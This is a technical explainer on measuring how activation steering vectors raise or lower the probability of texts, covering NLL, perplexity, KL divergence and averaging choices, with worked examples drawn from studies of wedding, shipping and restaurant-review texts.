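# Measuring which texts a steering vector makes more or less probable

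## Steering vectors, text probability and side effects

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to push the output towards some property, such as a topic, a tone or a personality trait. The model's weights don't change. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from the word "weddings". With this vector added, GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model that is small by present standards, continued an opening such as "I went up to my friend and said" with text about weddings.

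A language model also gives a probability to every text it could write, and a steering vector changes those probabilities for texts of all kinds. The wedding vector changes the probability of wedding speeches, but also of shipping reports, computer code and Dutch news. Researchers can therefore study a steering vector by computing how much more or less probable it makes each of a set of existing texts.

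### The probability of a text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 keeps "weddings" whole when a space comes before it but cuts the capitalised "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings". At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text x with tokens x1 to xn:

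p(x) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · … · p(xn | x1 … xn−1) · p(end | x1 … xn)

The last factor in the product is the probability that the text stops there. With this factor, the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one, so *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) can treat a language model as a probability distribution over them. Many people leave this factor out and get the probability that the model's output begins with x, which works as well for most purposes. For a chat model, the product covers only the tokens of the answer, and the question is taken as given.

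Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so people work with logarithms. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the same number with its sign reversed, so a lower NLL means a more probable text. If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.01, its log-likelihood is −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605, and its NLL is 4.605. These values use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat. A difference of one nat means one probability is about 2.72 times the other. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

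Long texts have a high NLL simply because they are long. Perplexity corrects for this. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the usual definition, the exponential of the average NLL per token:

perplexity(x) = exp(NLL(x) / n)

The perplexity of the three-token text is exp(4.605 / 3), or about 4.6. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step is equivalent to a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Perplexities from two different models can be hard to compare because the models may split the same text into different tokens. Steering doesn't change the tokenizer, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons between a model and its steered version.

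### Making a steering vector

Transformers, the networks behind these models, pass each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token is represented by a list of numbers called its activation (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL), and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Steering relies on the hypothesis that a concept such as sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along that direction produces more of the concept in the output.

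To find such a direction, Turner and colleagues run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations at one layer. They subtract the second set from the first and multiply the difference by a chosen number, the steering strength. Then they run the model on the user's prompt, add the result at the same layer, and run the remaining layers as usual. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" turned a continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of affection, but subtracting a blank from "Love" did not soften it. The measurements on wedding texts used "weddings" and a blank space, at layer 16, with strength 1.

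A single pair of prompts brings along accidents of wording. A later method, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs. In the formulation of Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, the steering vector v is a mean difference:

v = (1/N) · Σ [A(x⁺) − A(x⁻)]

A′(x) = A(x) + α · v

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the desired and undesired inputs of a pair, and the sum runs over all N pairs. A(x⁺) and A(x⁻) are their last-token activations at the chosen layer. A(x) is the activation for the text the model is processing, A′(x) is its replacement, and α is the steering strength. In one of their pairs, both inputs ask the same multiple-choice question about whether more power would help the model reach its objectives, but one ends with "(A)", for yes, and the other with "(B)", for no. Everything before the answer is identical, so the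 subtraction removes it. The gains from adding more pairs flattened out at around 80 to 100 pairs.

Researchers choose the layer and the strength by trial and error. Hao and colleagues got the best results at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and at layer 29 in Llama 3 70B. The desired answers became more frequent up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger. At strengths above 10 or below −10, the output was gibberish. These strengths don't carry over to other studies because the vectors differ in length. An "Anger" minus "Calm" vector of Turner and colleagues worked at strength 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. To avoid this problem, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale every vector to length one and then multiply it by a factor that evens out the differences between layers.

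Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as French text. A feature's direction becomes a steering vector when researchers add it to the model's activations. Two of the methods that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* work this way.

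### Two models, one set of texts

It helps to think of steering as producing a second model. Write p0 for the unsteered model and ps for the steered one. The likelihood change of a text is

D(x) = log ps(x) − log p0(x)

and it is positive where steering has made the text more probable. Because the probabilities of all texts add up to one under both models, D(x) cannot be positive everywhere. As Hao and colleagues point out, a vector that makes some sentences more probable has to make others less so.

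The standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over texts drawn from one of the two models, of the log of the ratio between the probability under that model and the probability under the other. Since one has to choose which model supplies the texts, there are two of them:

KL(p0||ps) = Σ p0(x) · log [p0(x) / ps(x)]

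KL(ps||p0) = Σ ps(x) · log [ps(x) / p0(x)]

The first is the average of −D(x) over texts the unsteered model writes, and the second is the average of D(x) over texts the steered model writes. Both are zero when the models assign every text the same probability and positive otherwise, although the log ratio for a single text can be positive or negative, as Amini and colleagues note. The sums run over infinitely many texts, so for real language models one has to estimate them from samples.

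*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gauges how large a divergence is by comparing it with the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average NLL that any model could reach. The study estimated this entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte for its texts, so a divergence of 0.1 bits per byte would be roughly a seventh of the entropy.

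An invented example shows what such figures leave out. A model can write only four texts, and a wedding vector changes their probabilities as follows.

| Text | p0(x) | ps(x) | D(x), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| Shipping report | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Python script | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dutch news item | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The changes in the last column sum to zero because the gain on the speech exactly cancels the two losses. Someone who reported only the average likelihood change over these four texts would conclude that the vector did nothing. The KL divergences do reveal a change, since neither is zero. KL(p0||ps) is 0.28 nats and KL(ps||p0) is 0.35. The second is larger because the steered model often writes the wedding speech, the text whose probability changed most. But many other rearrangements of probability would also give 0.28, so the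 figure can't be used to tell that the Dutch news item lost half its probability while the Python script lost none.

A side effect of steering is any change in the model's output other than the intended one. Here the wedding speech gained 0.30 in probability, so the other three texts had to lose 0.30 between them. If each had lost the same proportion, each would have kept two thirds of its probability, a likelihood change of −0.41. Instead, the shipping report and the Dutch item took the whole loss. A text-by-text measurement can show which texts lose probability and can help us judge whether the pattern makes sense given how the vector was made. Results in real models range from reassuring to odd. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector left text on other subjects almost as probable as before, while in a trial by Hao and colleagues with a French-language feature, the text that lost most was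 in Dutch.

### How reliable steering is at present

Steering vectors push in the right direction on average, but they often fail on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score for the other answer from its score for the desired one, with and without steering. This difference equals the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it measures relative likelihood for answers one token long. All seven ways they tried of writing the training prompts raised the difference on average. However, steering lowered it on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

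Steering worked well on the datasets whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering fails where the model does not represent the behaviour along a single direction. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model.

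Increasing the steering strength is a poor way to move resistant prompts. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A much larger strength moved nearly all of them, but the completions often became incoherent or wandered off topic. A direction can also detect a concept well and still be a poor steering vector for it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions of this kind that suppress the concept when added to the activations.

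Steering can also fail on new inputs. Hao and colleagues tested their vectors on 540 questions that another language model, DeepSeek R1, generated to resemble what users might really ask. The vectors made no clear difference to the behaviour they were meant to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards 36 traits of writing style. In both models, steering worked well for bullet points and a formal tone but badly for rhyme and screenplay format. Many traits weakened when the task changed to writing summaries or emails. The researchers also tried several methods of combining vectors, and with all of them the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew.

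Side effects are common. Ong and colleagues took three models and a list of 67 behaviours, steered towards each behaviour for which they had a working vector, and had another language model score the output on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect of one behaviour on another, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions of the same kind moved the scores by only about 0.007. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign in the two directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the output more open about uncertainty, while steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two vectors is symmetric, so it cannot predict these differences,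 and it accounted for at most 23% of the variation.

Yang and colleagues measured both intended effects and side effects for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and included prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. No activation steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline did without also doing more damage elsewhere, as measured by a combined score covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most methods, the intended effect and the side effects grew together as the strength increased. The combined score depends on how its parts are weighted, and the models are small, so the ranking might not hold for larger ones. Both this study and that of Ong and colleagues can find side effects only on behaviours or benchmarks chosen beforehand, and neither study included Dutch news.

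## Computing the change for one text and averaging over many

To find the likelihood change of a text, researchers give the same text to the unsteered and the steered model and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to its tokens. Neither model writes anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a text and split it into tokens.
2. Run the unsteered model over the whole text once. A transformer handles all positions in a single run, called a forward pass, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that could come next.
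3. At each position, look up the log-probability of the token that does come next in the text, and ignore the others.
4. Do the same with the steering vector added.
5. For each token, subtract the unsteered log-probability from the steered one. Then add up the differences.

D(x) = Σ [log ps(xt | x1 … xt−1) − log p0(xt | x1 … xt−1)]

Both models predict each token from the text's actual earlier tokens, even where they would have continued differently. This method, called teacher forcing, involves no random sampling, so repeating the measurement gives the same result apart from rounding.

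As an invented example, take the sentence "They married in June", somewhere after an opening line, with each word as one token.

| Token | Unsteered probability | Steered probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| married | 0.02 | 0.10 | +1.609 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.105 |
| June | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The unsteered model gives the sentence a probability of 0.001 and the steered model 0.0045, so D = ln 4.5 = 1.50 nats. That is 0.376 nats per token, and the perplexity ratio is exp(−0.376), or 0.69. Nearly all of the change comes from "married", which became five times as probable. Two other tokens did not change, and "in" became slightly less probable. Neither the sum nor the ratio shows which tokens changed, so it is worth saving the difference for each token as well.

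Real computations also contain some numerical noise. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares log-probabilities computed in 16-bit numbers with and without a cache of earlier results. On the first batch, the two agreed to within 0.1 on every token. The actual differences may be smaller, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a sum, but 0.1 is also the size of the change at "in" in the example. A quick check is to run the steering code with strength 0, which should give a likelihood change of zero for every text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar run at strength 0, meant to catch any differences between the copy of the model used for steering and the system that produced the original responses.

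### Which positions to steer and which to score

The steered run should add the vector at the same positions as in normal use, which differ between studies. Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the text. Their wedding vector is the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, "weddings" and a blank. Both prompts begin with the same automatic start marker, so the activations there are identical and cancel out. The vector therefore directly changes the activations only at the first token of the text. It affects later tokens through attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

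The activation at the first token's position produces the prediction of the second token. Turner and colleagues exclude this prediction from the score, and for longer vectors they exclude the predictions from every position the vector directly modifies. They had found that adding a vector at the last position of a prompt reliably broke the syntax of what followed, perhaps because the model could no longer integrate the addition through attention. This damage rarely matters in normal use. If the prompt is longer than the vector, it already contains the tokens that follow the modified positions, so the model does not generate them. Including those predictions in the score would count damage that does not appear in normal output.

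Leaving out a prediction has the same effect on the score as using the unsteered prediction at that position. The score still compares two proper probability distributions, although the second comes from a model that is steered slightly less.

Other studies add the vector at every token position. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the researchers scaled their vector to length one, multiplied it by the strength and added it at every position in layer 40 during generation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat a steering vector as an addition to a layer's bias, a constant added at every position. Turner and colleagues' rule would leave nothing to score in these cases. It is also unnecessary, since the steered model always generates text from these modified activations. The same vector at the same strength can therefore change likelihoods quite differently in the two set-ups,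 so figures from one are a poor guide to the other.

Context length also matters when the vector is added only at the start. Its influence on the thousandth token may be weak, so averaging over a long document could hide damage near the beginning. Turner and colleagues split their documents into sentences and computed log-probabilities for each one separately, which keeps every token fairly close to the vector.

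### Questions and answers

A chat model reads the question and answer as one sequence, whose log-likelihood is the sum of a part for the question and a part for the answer. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the answer part to compare 552 language models. The answers are fixed in advance, and the models generate nothing. In the paper's example, the question asks for the capital of Japan, and the score covers only the tokens of "The capital is Tokyo." and the marker that ends the answer.

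The sum has to exclude the question because the user writes it. If a vector made French questions less probable but didn't change the probability of the answers, a score over the whole sequence would fall even though the answers were just as probable. The question still affects the result because the probability of every answer token depends on it, so both runs need the same question in the same chat format. *Genesis Steering* includes a comparable score, the mean log-likelihood of a response under a chat model minus its mean log-likelihood under that chat model's base model. Both models receive the response in the chat model's format.

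The model predicts the answer's first token at the last position before the answer. Steering that starts at the answer's first token therefore cannot change the prediction of that token, and the likelihood change for a one-token answer such as "Yes" will be exactly zero at any steering strength.

Xu and colleagues score answers in pairs. For each question they take one answer that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They subtract the NLL of the first answer from that of the second, which gives the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, and they follow this number as the steering gets stronger. The change that steering causes in it is

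D(favourable review) − D(unfavourable review)

Taking the difference between the two reviews' likelihood changes cancels any effect they share, such as a general loss of fluency. This helps measure the intended effect but hides side effects. If the favourable review has a likelihood change of −1 and the unfavourable one −3, the difference is +2 and the steering appears to work, although both reviews became less probable.

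To detect such losses, Xu and colleagues compute a second number from the sum of the two probabilities. In their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the first number at first grew roughly in line with the steering strength and then levelled off. The second was highest near strength zero and declined in both directions. Any probability that shifts to answers outside the pair lowers the second number, even if those answers are equally good reviews in other words. Similarly, the change in likelihood of any fixed answer applies only to its exact wording, and a vector can make that wording less probable while making a paraphrase more probable.

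### Sums, means per token and means per byte

The sum D(x) measures how much more or less probable steering makes a text. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average change per token. Dividing it instead by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, gives the average change per byte, which does not depend on how the tokenizer split the text. These three measures can rank the same texts differently, as these invented figures show.

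| Text | Tokens | Bytes | D, nats | D per token | D per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They married in June" | 4 | 20 | +1.50 | +0.376 | +0.075 |
| Long wedding article | 500 | 2,250 | +10.00 | +0.020 | +0.004 |
| English shipping report | 100 | 450 | −7.00 | −0.070 | −0.016 |
| Dutch news item | 100 | 300 | −6.00 | −0.060 | −0.020 |

The long article has the greatest increase by sum, but the four-word sentence has by far the greatest increase per token and per byte. The shipping report has the greatest decrease by sum and per token, while the Dutch item has the greatest decrease per byte.

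Length affects both ends of a ranking even when the steering has no systematic effect. If the changes at different tokens are independent and average zero, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and the typical size of their mean shrinks at the same rate. Going from 4 tokens to 400 makes the sum about ten times larger and the mean about ten times smaller. A ranking by sums therefore tends to have long texts at both ends, and a ranking by means tends to have short ones. Hao and colleagues picked out the texts whose loss rose and fell most with their French feature but did not specify whether the loss was a sum or a mean, so it is hard to tell how much length affected which texts they found.

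The argument for measuring per byte comes from comparing models with different tokenizers. Such models can have different scores per token even when they give every string the same log-likelihood, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out. Steering doesn't change the tokenizer, but a similar problem arises when comparing texts. Tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to split other languages into smaller pieces, so the same total loss is smaller per token. In the table, the Dutch item has three bytes per token and the shipping report has four and a half, a large enough difference that switching from tokens to bytes reverses their order.

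Means per byte also make results from different collections easier to compare. For texts that average 972 bytes, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) converts a KL divergence of 1,000 nats per text between two models to 1.03 nats, or 1.48 bits, per byte. Compressing text from one model using the other's probabilities would then take an extra 1.48 bits per byte.

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to choose texts of similar length. In the same study, researchers cut documents into pieces of up to 1,024 bytes, discarded those under 256 bytes, and drew 10,000 of the rest at random. If every piece had the same number of bytes, the sum and the mean per byte would give the same ranking.

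### From single texts to a collection

Researchers usually report an average over many texts, and the sign of the result can depend on how they weight the texts. The four-word sentence and the shipping report from the table are an example. If each text counts equally, the average change per token is (0.376 − 0.070) / 2, or +0.153, and the perplexity ratio is 0.86, so steering made the texts more predictable on average. If each token counts equally, the total change is −5.50 nats over 104 tokens, or −0.053 per token, and the ratio is 1.05, so steering made them less predictable on average.

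Turner and colleagues let each document count equally. They compute the mean log-probability per token for each document under both models, subtract, and average the differences over all documents with a similar share of wedding words. To limit sampling noise, they use only groups of more than 1,000 documents. The perplexity ratio of a group is then

perplexity ratio = exp(−average difference)

Their printed formula has the minus sign in front of the exponential, which would make every ratio negative. It belongs in the exponent.

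A few texts with extreme values can dominate an average. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* clipped the lowest 2% of its log-likelihoods for this reason. Clipping seems sensible for a general comparison of a thousand models, but in a search for side effects it could remove the most interesting evidence, since the search is meant to find texts whose probability falls sharply under steering.

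### What the average means depends on who wrote the texts

The average of D(x) has a different meaning for texts written by the unsteered model, by the steered model and by people. The reasoning starts from exp D(x), which is ps(x) / p0(x), the factor by which steering multiplies the probability of a text. Over texts that the unsteered model writes, this factor averages exactly 1:

Σ p0(x) · exp D(x) = Σ p0(x) · [ps(x) / p0(x)] = Σ ps(x) = 1

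This proof works because p0(x) cancels and the steered probabilities add up to one. It also appears in *Approximating KL Divergence (and its applications in RL)*. As a numerical example, suppose a model can give only three answers to a question.

| Answer | Unsteered probability | Steered probability | exp D | D, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.167 | +0.154 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | −1.099 |
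| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.000 | +0.693 |

Ten answers in the unsteered proportions would be six A, three B and one C. Their factors add up to 7 + 1 + 2 = 10, so the average factor is 1.

**Texts from the unsteered model.** The average of D itself follows from a property of the logarithm: ln r is never more than r − 1, and the two are equal only when r is 1. With exp D(x) in place of r, this becomes

D(x) ≤ exp D(x) − 1

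The right-hand side averages zero over texts sampled from the unsteered model, so the average of D over those texts cannot be positive. By definition, this average equals −KL(p0||ps), which is −0.168 in the example. It is negative even though two of the three answers became more probable, because B lost most of its probability and the unsteered model gives B three times as often as C.

Any change to the model, good or bad, therefore makes the texts the unsteered model wrote less probable on average. Even a vector that corrected a factual error would do so, because the unsteered model often wrote the error. Hao and colleagues found that steering raises perplexity on the model's own answers. The increase alone is not evidence of damage, though its size may be informative. In a small sample, the average change can also be positive by chance, since estimates of this kind vary a good deal, as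 Amini and colleagues note. The rule also requires samples from the model's full distribution, without decoding settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

The rule holds for the total change over a text but can fail for the mean change per token. Suppose steering raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of a ten-token answer from 0.9 to 0.8. The likelihood changes are +0.69 and −0.12, and their average over unsteered answers is −0.04, consistent with the rule. Dividing each change by the answer's length before averaging gives +0.69 and −0.012, and the average becomes +0.06. A positive average of this kind could simply mean that steering favours short answers. Dividing the total change by the total number of tokens avoids the problem because it cannot alter the sign.

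**Texts from the steered model.** The same argument works with the models exchanged. Over steered texts, exp(−D) averages 1, so the average of D, which equals KL(ps||p0), cannot be negative. Ten answers in the steered proportions would be seven A, one B and two C, with an average likelihood change of +0.137. A positive average does not indicate quality either. A steered model that produced gibberish would have a large average, because it would assign its own gibberish a much higher probability than the unsteered model does.

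People who train language models by reinforcement learning use the same calculation. They sample texts from the model being trained, score them under that model and the original, and track the average difference during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a very large average difference usually means a bug or a broken model.

Scores under both the steered and unsteered models are necessary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores steered responses only under the unsteered model, with a system prompt for aligned behaviour. As a baseline, it computes the same NLL per token for that model's own responses. The gap is a reasonable check on how natural the steered text looks, but it can be much smaller than the KL divergence if steering makes the output more uniform. In the three-answer example, the unsteered model's average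 NLL is 0.94 on steered answers and 0.90 on its own. The gap of 0.04 is less than a third of KL(ps||p0), because the steered model concentrates on fewer answers and the calculation leaves out its own NLL. An average per token also does not show changes in length, which the paper counts separately. One of its methods lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when steering towards compassion at high strengths.

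For chat models, both results hold for each question separately, and researchers can average over the questions. Oyama and colleagues define the divergence between two models this way. The questions can come from any source, but the average applies only to questions like those in the collection. A vector that hardly changes answers to arithmetic problems might greatly change answers to personal questions.

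**Texts written by people.** Now treat the collection as a sample from some source that produces each text with probability data(x). Adding and subtracting log data(x) splits the average into two parts:

Σ data(x) · D(x) = Σ data(x) · log [data(x) / p0(x)] − Σ data(x) · log [data(x) / ps(x)]

= KL(data||p0) − KL(data||ps)

The first term is the distance from the source to the unsteered model, and the second is the distance from the source to the steered model. Neither can be measured, because nobody knows data(x), the true probability of a human text, but data(x) cancels when the second term is subtracted from the first. The average is positive if steering has brought the model closer to the source and negative if steering has moved the model further away.

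Suppose one group of people gives the answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average likelihood change on their answers is 0.353 − 0.109, or about +0.24. Another group gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the average change on its answers under the same steering is 0.093 − 0.512, or about −0.42. Steering can therefore move the average either way on human texts, but not on the model's own, so Turner and colleagues could learn something from the sign of the change on wedding texts. The average can also go either way on texts by a third model, such as essays a researcher has asked a stronger model to write.

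An average over human texts does not estimate the divergence between the two models. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* includes a similar warning about a related formula. That formula gives an unbiased estimate of a KL divergence only on tokens sampled from the right model. On tokens from any other source, it estimates neither direction of the divergence. The average change on human texts can therefore be zero even when steering has changed the model a lot, if it has made some texts in the collection more probable and others less probable.

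The spread of the changes can reveal such a rearrangement. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* proves that half the variance of D over texts from the source approximates the KL divergence, provided that both models approximate the source well. If the source matches the unsteered model in the three-answer example, half the variance is 0.198, while the exact divergences in the two directions are 0.168 and 0.137. The approximation is rough here because B lost two thirds of its probability, and it should improve with weaker steering. It gives the same value for both directions, so it cannot show which divergence is larger.

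## Tests on texts sorted by subject

Checking steering vectors against existing texts goes back to Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who introduced activation addition. In *Activation Addition*, an early version of their steering paper, they tested whether a vector made from the word "weddings" makes text about weddings more probable without making other text less probable. They sorted texts by subject and then computed a perplexity ratio for each group. A ratio below 1 means that steering made the texts more probable.

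### Wedding and shipping sentences

The team asked GPT-4 to summarise recent trends in the wedding industry in one to two pages, then made the same request about the shipping industry to get unrelated text. They split both summaries into sentences and scored each sentence under GPT-2-XL with and without the vector. They did this for each of the model's 48 layers, always at strength 1.

Adding the vector before any layer except the first made the wedding sentences more probable, especially in the early layers. At layers earlier than 9, however, it also made the shipping sentences clearly less probable. The researchers think that steering this early makes the model produce wedding words whatever the subject, perhaps leaving it unable to write about anything else. Between layers 10 and 17, the vector still made the wedding sentences more probable but no longer made the shipping sentences less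 probable. In the last layers both ratios approached 1, so the vector had little effect.

The team also scored Wikipedia descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread, and the curves had the same shape as for shipping. In total, the tests covered a few dozen sentences on three unrelated subjects.

Turner and colleagues next varied the strength from −1 to 4 at two layers. At layer 6, greater strength lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences but raised it sharply on the others. At layer 16, perplexity on the wedding sentences fell up to a strength of about 3 while perplexity on the others stayed level. Above 3, the model began to deteriorate at this layer too. The researchers used larger strengths for some of their sample outputs and acknowledge that some of these probably did damage. They found the same pattern at the same two layers of GPT-J, a model with four times as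 many parameters.

The best layer depends on what one measures. Turner and colleagues also had the steered model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times for each layer. Wedding words were most frequent with the vector at layer 6, where more than 90% of the completions contained one, against about 2% without steering. But layer 6 is in the range where the shipping sentences lost probability, and someone who chose the layer by counting wedding words would have missed this side effect.

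At layer 16, the wedding sentences gain a lot of probability while the shipping sentences lose none, even though the probabilities of all texts add up to one. This may be because few texts are about weddings. Suppose wedding texts make up 0.1% of what the model would write, and steering makes them 20 times as probable. Their share rises to 2%, and the share of all other texts falls from 99.9% to 98%. If the loss is spread evenly over those other texts, each has a likelihood change of −0.019 nats. For a sentence of 25 tokens, that gives a perplexity ratio of 1.0008, which is too close to 1 to notice. The flat result for shipping is consistent with an evenly spread loss, but three subjects are too few to establish that the loss is even.

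### Steering compared with prompting

Adding a vector made from "weddings" might have the same effect as typing the word in front of the text. To test this, Turner and colleagues scored the sentences again in two runs. In one, they put a blank in front of each sentence and added the vector. In the other, they put "weddings" there and used the unsteered model. The blank makes each sentence start at the same position in both runs. The perplexity ratios were as follows.

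| Sentences | Steering vector | Word in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector and the word raised the log-probability of the wedding sentences by similar amounts, 0.134 and 0.117 nats per token. The vector barely changed the log-probability of the other sentences, but the word lowered it by 0.124 nats per token. At that rate, the log-probability of a 25-token sentence falls by 3.1 nats, which makes the sentence about 22 times less probable.

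The unsteered model's prediction may be reasonable, since a text that opens with "weddings" usually continues with weddings and a sentence about freight is unlikely to follow. The vector evidently gives the model a weaker or more selective hint than the word does. Turner and colleagues take the result as good evidence that steering works at least partly by a different mechanism from adding a word, and the figures support this.

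The comparison is less useful for deciding whether steering is better than prompting. As the researchers point out, someone who wanted text about weddings would more likely write an instruction such as "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot" than prompt the model with the bare word. People who steer models for practical purposes would also put more work into the vector. A fair test would compare the best instruction with the best vector on both kinds of sentences.

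### Web documents grouped by wedding words

GPT-4's summaries are unlike the web pages OpenAI trained GPT-2 on, so GPT-2 may predict them poorly enough that even a crude hint about the subject helps. Turner and colleagues ran a larger test on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data, where an improvement would be harder to achieve.

They searched the documents for nine words: "wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". Then they drew 300,000 documents at random, half with at least one of these words and half with none. They sorted the documents by their share of wedding words into bins half a percentage point wide. For example, a document of 800 tokens with 6 wedding words has a share of 0.75% and goes into the bin from 0.5% to 1%.

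The perplexity ratio was about 1 in bins where wedding words were rarest and about 0.96 where they made up 3% of the text. A ratio of 0.96 is a gain of 0.041 nats per token, or about 20 nats over a document of 500 tokens. The effect per token is much smaller than for GPT-4's wedding sentences, probably because nearly every sentence in a summary of the wedding industry is about weddings, while a web page with a few wedding words may be mostly about something else.

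Much of the gain may come from the nine words themselves. In a smaller sample of the same documents, five of these words had average gains between 0.6 and 1.6 nats. If wedding words made up 3% of a document and gained 1 nat each, they would add 0.03 nats per token, about three quarters of the measured 0.041. The other 97% of the text would account for the remaining 0.011. By this rough estimate, the vector mainly raises the probability of wedding words and only slightly improves the prediction of the surrounding text.

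The documents without wedding words provide better evidence about side effects than the shipping sentences did, because there were 150,000 of these documents, on whatever subjects Reddit users had linked to. The ratio stayed near 1 at the low end of the scale, so the vector is very unlikely to have done general damage to the model's predictions of web text.

But an average over so many documents can hide a large loss in a few. Suppose 1% of the documents without wedding words, or 1,500 of them, each lost 0.2 nats per token, while the rest did not change. The average loss would be 0.002 nats per token, for a ratio of 1.002, which is too small to notice on a chart. Yet a 500-token document among those 1,500 would have lost 100 nats. Reporting the spread within each bin, or the lowest percentile, would show whether any such documents exist.

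### Restaurant reviews and the "worst" vector

The same researchers ran another test, which they left out of the paper, on sentiment instead of subject. From about 10,000 Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet restaurant, they sampled 100 negative reviews (one or two stars), 100 neutral ones (three stars) and 100 positive ones (four or five stars). They made a vector by subtracting a blank from "worst" and scored the reviews sentence by sentence. Each sentence kept its review's label, so a remark about easy parking in a one-star review would count as negative.

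Adding the vector at strength 1 raised perplexity in the earliest layers but lowered it on all three classes past layer 4. Perplexity fell most on the negative reviews (to a ratio of about 0.96 in the middle layers), less on the neutral ones and least on the positive ones. This order held at nearly every layer and strength. In a few late layers, the order of the neutral and positive reviews reversed, which the researchers attributed to noise.

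Hao and colleagues later wrote that perplexity in this experiment increased on positive reviews and decreased on negative ones. But the original figures show that, past the early layers, positive reviews also became more probable, though by less than negative ones. Hao and colleagues have the order of the classes right but treat a smaller gain as a loss. Some kinds of text must have become less probable, but none of the three classes of review did.

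All three classes can gain because texts written by people become more probable on average whenever steering brings the model closer to their source. Restaurant reviews of every rating share features such as a first-person voice and strong opinions. A vector made from "worst" may push the model towards text that judges things, which would bring it closer to five-star reviews as well as one-star reviews. The invented figures below show how the probabilities could still add up to one.

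| Kind of text | Unsteered probability | Steered probability | Likelihood change, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.020 | 0.040 | +0.69 |
| Neutral reviews | 0.010 | 0.015 | +0.41 |
| Positive reviews | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.18 |
| Everything else | 0.940 | 0.909 | −0.03 |

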